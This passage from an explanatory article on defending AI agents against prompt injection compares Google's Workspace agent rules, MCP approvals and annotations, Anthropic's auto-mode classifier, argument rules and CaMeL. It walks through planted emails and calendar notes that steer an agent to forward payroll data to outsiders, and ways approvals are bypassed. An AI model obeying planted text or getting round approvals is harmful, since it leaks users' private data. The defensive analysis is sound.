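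Until now, most agents have used the same general-purpose interfaces as any other program. A nightly backup without AI can still use them. The definition of an agent is broad and may cover a personal script that passes someone's inbox to a language model. Google hasn't said how it will treat hobbyists.

The addendum also limits what agents' makers can do with Workspace data. They may not train models on it or use it to build a product that competes with Workspace. They may keep search indexes, user profiles and similar material derived from it for at most 30 days, and must delete a user's data when that user disconnects. An assistant that indexes years of email to answer questions about old contracts would have to rebuild its index every month. The time limit and the deletion rule leave less private data on makers' servers for an attacker to find.

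In May, Google's *New* (2026) named misuse of its interfaces and "unintended large-scale data egress" as risks of agents acting at scale. In November, TrustList reports, Google argued that its older interfaces were meant for applications working at human speed, where a valid token implied that the user wanted the action. It said that with agents, "a valid token is no longer enough". Workspace handles more than 2.8 trillion calls a month, about a million every second.

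Under the new arrangement, each agent has its own client ID, so administrators can distinguish it from people and other programs, and it requests only the scopes it needs. A person has to confirm before an agent sends email, changes who can see a file or makes bulk edits. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presented the servers as part of a common set of security controls for companies' agents.

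Google is right that a valid token doesn't show what the user wanted. If one supplier provides everyone's tools, developers also can't add a tool for forwarding rules just because it was easy to write.

The rule will do less against a single planted email. According to Smith, agents that ignore it will still be able to call the older interfaces, though only at the standard usage limits and in breach of the terms. Those limits slow down a program that copies millions of messages, but an attacker who wants one payroll email needs only a few calls. Google also relies at first on developers to tick a box declaring that their software is an agent. The terms forbid disguising an agent, and Google can suspend the account of anyone who does, but a dishonest developer has an obvious reason not to tick the box.

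The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported a backlash from business customers and developers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes several of them from that article. Peter Liu, whose company Compound makes a platform for financial agents, has to rebuild the part that fetches customers' calendars. He thinks Google wants everyone on its servers so that it can limit what agents do. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote "You are in their walled garden" and said the firm might leave Gmail. Joshua McKenty, who runs the security company Polyguard, worries that Google's own agents will get privileges that others don't.

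Liu objects to an effect that a security engineer would want, since the rule is meant to limit what agents do. McKenty's complaint is harder to answer because the public server lacks the sending tools that partners seem to have. Smith notes that, from February, other developers also can't return to the older interface without breaking the terms. If sending is too risky for the public server, Google should explain which precautions make it acceptable for partners.

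Developers can make 5,000 requests a day for free, and from 1 April larger users will pay between 10 and 50 cents per 1,000 requests. Google told The Information that more than 99% of active developers who use agents with Workspace would stay within the free tier. It also said that its own agents must follow the same rules and that it is working to close the gap between the old interfaces and the new servers.

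A company can have both security and commercial reasons for the same rule. Security easily explains the confirmations and separate identities, but the ban on building competing products is hard to explain that way. Adding the operations that Google's servers leave out will help developers, but it will also bring back many of the operations that make an agent dangerous. The servers' security will then depend more on the confirmations and less on leaving operations out.

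### Whether people restore the access

The main objection to all these methods is that restrictions make an agent less useful, so people will remove them. Adam and colleagues write that users "are sure to disable quickly" any blanket restriction that gets in their way, such as a sandbox without network access. They offer no data on how often this happens, but their single sandbox shows why users might do it. It blocked work the user had requested and failed to stop two of the three unwanted effects, so a user would have noticed the lost work far more than the protection.

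The reaction to Google's rule is some evidence that customers resist limits, although they are also complaining about the price and the work of rebuilding. The rule affects some tasks more than others. McKenty uses one agent to find urgent messages in Gmail and another to draft replies, and Google's public server can do most of this. Appenzeller's firm has agents that create documents and forward travel receipts. Creating documents should still work, but forwarding is available only to partners.

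Drive has similar gaps. An agent can write a report there but can't move it to the right folder or share it with the team. A user who runs into this every day has a strong reason to give the agent a signed-in browser. If they do, the restriction would have enlarged the attack surface, because the agent can do both of those things and much more through the browser.

Developers can often avoid this by replacing a broad tool with a narrower one instead of removing it. An agent that forwards receipts could use a tool like `forward_receipt` instead of one that can forward any message to any address. `forward_receipt` takes a message's identifier and forwards that message to the company's expenses address, which the developer has fixed in the code. An attacker could still make the agent forward the wrong message, but only to that address. The token behind the tool would still permit sending mail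 to anyone, so the developer would have to keep the token where the agent and its other tools can't reach it.

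## Checking each call before it runs

An agent that answers customers needs `send_message`, so its developer can't remove the tool. The software around the model can still examine every call, because it receives the recipient and the text before the message is sent.

### Google's confirmation prompts

Google builds confirmation prompts into its Workspace servers, and TrustList names three actions that trigger them: sending email, changing who can see a file and making bulk edits. Google chooses the triggers, so they don't depend on how an agent's developer judges the risk. Creating a calendar event isn't among the three, although an invitation, like an email, can send private text to an outsider.

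Google's guide for developers, *Handle user approvals with form elicitation*, covers approvals that use elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a server ask the user for information while it is handling a call. In form mode, which Model Context Protocol (2025) describes, the server sends a message and a list of fields, the client displays them in its own way, and the answer goes back to the server. The user can accept, decline or dismiss the request. For the note to Ana, a good form would show her address and the full text. A form that only said "Allow this agent to send a message?" would leave out the details the user needs to check.

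The model takes no part in this exchange, so an attacker can't use a planted email to make it skip the question. Elicitation is therefore a stronger check than the `confirmed=true` setting on the Proton server, which a manipulated model can fill in itself.

But the form passes through the client, and the client's settings can decide the answer. *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two such settings in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One makes Codex reject every elicitation request without showing it to the user. The other, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, makes Codex approve every request, so a server would receive approval even though no one had given it.

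MCP also has a URL mode, in which the server sends the user to a web page outside the client. A confirmation on Google's own page would be harder for the client to answer, but an agent with a signed-in browser might be able to click the confirm button.

Some products let administrators set the rule. In Workspace Studio, a separate Google product for automating routine tasks, they can require approval for steps that share data outside the organisation, according to Google's *Require approval for flows*. Because this rule depends on where the data is going, a task that sends fifty internal messages and one external one would need one approval, compared with 51 under a rule covering all outgoing messages.

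### How often people approve without reading

The best evidence on how people respond to permission prompts comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Someone who read every prompt closely would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the commands were harmless, so these rates don't prove that people are careless.

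A better test of permission prompts is whether people reject dangerous calls. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

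The testers had no code of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated check. But even if real users caught three times as many of these commands, they would still miss more than half.

Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is much the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

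People respond differently when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. If people do read plans more carefully, an agent that has to move the meeting and write to Ana should ask about both actions at once, and its software should then allow only what the person approved.

These results are a problem for Meta's Rule of Two, which falls back on human approval when an agent has all three risky properties. Approval offers little protection when a person is on their fiftieth prompt of the afternoon, though they may well read a prompt that appears once a week.

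### Letting another model decide

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block a call. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow.

Reading files and editing them within the project need no check. A classifier checks most other calls, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, starting with a quick filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags a call, the classifier considers it again, reasoning step by step. If the classifier blocks the call, Claude looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user gets manual prompts again.

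The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. Text in a planted email therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent can't argue for a bad call. The classifier treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant a different job. Guessing which Ana to email would be the same kind of choice.

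In the comparison with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The classifier did less well on subtler cases. It missed 17% of the 52 real actions Anthropic collected for the earlier post, in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorisation. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier also wrongly blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary calls (0.4%).

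Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted text. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. This is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent, which reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

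All these figures come from coding agents, and a mailbox may be harder to protect. For code, the classifier can check whether a destination is public or private. Email normally goes to outside addresses, so an outside address is a much weaker warning sign. The classifier also doesn't see the tools' results, so if the user never typed an address, it can't distinguish an address the agent found in an email from one the agent made up.

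### MCP's tool annotations

Before a client can ask about risky calls, it needs to know which tools are risky. MCP lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives their meanings and defaults, and the last two columns apply them to the example toolset:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | `label_message` | `create_event` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | False | False |
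| `destructiveHint` | Its changes can destroy something, not just add to it | True | True if it accepts `TRASH` | False |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False | True | False, because a second call creates a second event |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | True | False | True if it can invite outside guests |

A client that follows the defaults treats a tool with no hints as one that can change and destroy things, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and interacts with the outside world. Many servers leave the hints out, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

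A client might run read-only tools without asking and show a warning before destructive ones. `label_message` doesn't fit this scheme well, because a hint describes the whole tool rather than each call. If the developer marks it as destructive, the user gets a warning every time the agent adds a "Tax" label, but if it's marked as harmless, the agent can move mail to Trash without a warning.

`create_event` is non-destructive, since it only adds an event, but it can still send the payroll to a stranger. None of the four hints records whether a tool can send private text to outsiders. Nuxt, a web framework with its own MCP toolkit, gives sample hints for a tool that creates records, with both `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` set to false. Those values suit a private database, but a developer who copied them for `create_event` would be telling clients that the tool never deals with outsiders.

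A dishonest developer can also mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. The protocol doesn't prevent this, which is why MCP tells clients not to trust hints from unknown servers. While the project was discussing the proposal, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust.

A false `readOnlyHint: true` can remove a prompt the user needed, while a false `destructiveHint: true` only adds an unnecessary one. A client could therefore accept warnings from any server, but accept claims that a tool is safe only from servers it has reason to trust. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed, which would include a malicious one.

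In March, no MCP client used the hints to explain a call in its approval prompts. Five proposals for new or related annotations were open, and some would help a client detect when a session combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The client could then let the agent send mail without approval until it had read a stranger's email, and require approval after that.

### Rules on arguments

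Ordinary code can also check the arguments of a call. A rule such as "send only to addresses the user named" distinguishes a note to Ana from an email to a stranger, although both use `send_message`. For the ten example tools, a developer might write:

```
named = addresses the user typed in this request,
        plus the saved addresses of contacts the user named

send_message     run if every recipient is in named, otherwise ask
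create_event     run if every guest is in named, otherwise ask
update_event     run if every added guest is in named, otherwise ask
label_message    refuse to add TRASH or SPAM
delete_message   ask
delete_event     ask
```

The three read-only tools and `create_draft` have no rule. When the user asks to move the meeting with Ana and tell her, the software finds `ana@example.com` among the saved contacts and adds it to `named`. The call to `update_event` changes only the time, and the call to `send_message` goes to Ana, so both run without a prompt. If the saved contacts include two Anas, the software should ask which one the user means before adding either.

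Suppose the notes of another event tell the agent to forward the payroll thread to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, the software finds that the address isn't in `named` and asks the user. The user only wanted to move a meeting, so a request to send a payroll email to an unfamiliar recipient is easier to judge than most prompts. There will also be few prompts like it.

However, the rule checks only who receives the message, not what it contains. If the planted text says to send the payroll to Ana, the call still runs.

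The rule can also block legitimate tasks. For example, the user may ask the agent to answer a question from a supplier who isn't a saved contact. The developer could allow replies to the sender of a conversation that the user has opened. Allowing replies to any sender would defeat the rule, because an attacker can become a sender by emailing the user.

Progent, which Wu and colleagues tested on email agents, enforces rules about the arguments of each tool call. Unlike a classifier, these rules always give the same result for the same call, however persuasive the email is. But they work only when the arguments show what the call will do. A rule can check the recipient of `send_message`, whereas a rule for Cloudflare's `execute` would have to determine the effect of JavaScript code.

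### CaMeL and the origin of data

The rules above let the payroll reach Ana because the software has no record of where the text of the message came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which keeps this record.

CaMeL uses two models. The planner sees the user's request and the tool definitions, and writes a short program before anyone has read an email or event. The reader extracts information from untrusted text, but can't call tools. For the request about Ana, the planner might write:

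```python
events = list_events(start="2026-12-07", end="2026-12-11")
found = ask_reader("Find the meeting with Ana and her address", events)
update_event(event_id=found.event_id, start="2026-12-10T15:00")
send_message(to=found.address, text="Our meeting is now on Thursday at three.")
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs these lines in order. A calendar note that says "forward the payroll" has no effect, because the program has no step that reads or forwards the payroll, and the reader can't add one.

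Fixing the steps in advance isn't enough, though. An attacker could write in an event's notes that Ana has a new address, and the reader might return that address as `found.address`. The program would then send the message to the attacker without any change to the plan.

To prevent this, the interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. When the interpreter computes a new value from old ones, the new value inherits their records. The record for `found.address` therefore shows that it came from calendar text that outsiders can write. Before running `send_message`, the interpreter checks a policy, which might require the recipient to come from the user or the address book. The attacker's address fails this check, so the interpreter can refuse the call or ask the user.

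The records also close the gap in the argument rule. If the message contained text from the payroll thread, its record would list the people allowed to read that thread. Ana isn't one of them, so the interpreter wouldn't send her the message.

This caution produces false alarms. The reader processed the whole calendar, including the notes, so even Ana's real address is recorded as coming from untrusted text and fails the policy. The developer could avoid this by adding a tool that lets the program take the address straight from the address book.

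CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in *AgentDojo*, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. In exchange, the developer gets a guarantee that a low attack success rate in a test doesn't provide. It holds whatever the planted text contains, as long as the policies are right and the interpreter has no bugs.

For an agent that handles a company's mail, losing seven percentage points seems a reasonable tradeoff. But like the tool filter, CaMeL struggles with a request such as "do whatever Ana asks in her last email", because the planner has to write the steps before the reader processes the email. CaMeL also can't stop a planted email from making the reader write a misleading summary.

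*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before each step, which would let planted text influence the plan. In the paper, the planner instead writes out the possible branches in advance, such as what to do if a login page appears. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, agents using this method kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can still change what is on the screen to make the agent take the wrong branch, but the agent can't leave the plan. For now, the method reduces performance much more for agents that work through a screen than for agents that use separate tools.

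### What each added tool costs

Someone has to do more work for each of these methods as the toolset grows, but not always the same person:

| Method | Who does the work | What adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | The user | Each call that needs approval |
| Classifier | The classifier's maker, plus computing time | Each call it checks, and new kinds of danger |
| Annotations | The server's developer | Four hints for each tool |
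| Argument rules | The agent's developer or an administrator | A rule for most tools that change something |
| CaMeL | The agent's developer | A policy for each risky tool, and a record of origin for each tool's results |

The number of prompts a tool adds depends on how often the agent calls it, and a tool used all day may add dozens. Those prompts also affect how carefully users check other tools' calls. If people become less attentive after 50 prompts, as the testers did, asking them about every calendar change makes them less likely to notice a bad email.

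The ten example tools needed six rules. At the same rate, the Codex session with 232 tools would need about 139. Many of those rules could share a condition, as the rules for `send_message` and the two calendar tools do, but someone would still have to read each tool's arguments to find which one holds a recipient, and check again whenever the server's developer changed the tool.

If a developer wrote a rule for every pair of tools, the number of rules would grow much faster than the number of tools. An agent with 30 entry points and 30 exit points has 900 entry-exit pairs. If the system tracks where data came from, the developer describes each of the 60 tools once, and the interpreter determines which data may flow to which tools. This is a strong argument for using CaMeL's approach with large toolsets, even though it takes more work to set up than a few argument rules.

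When a server adds a tool that has no rule yet, the software can ask the user about each call to it instead of allowing or blocking every call. This is a sensible compromise for one or two new tools, but with many, users again get so many prompts that they stop reading them.
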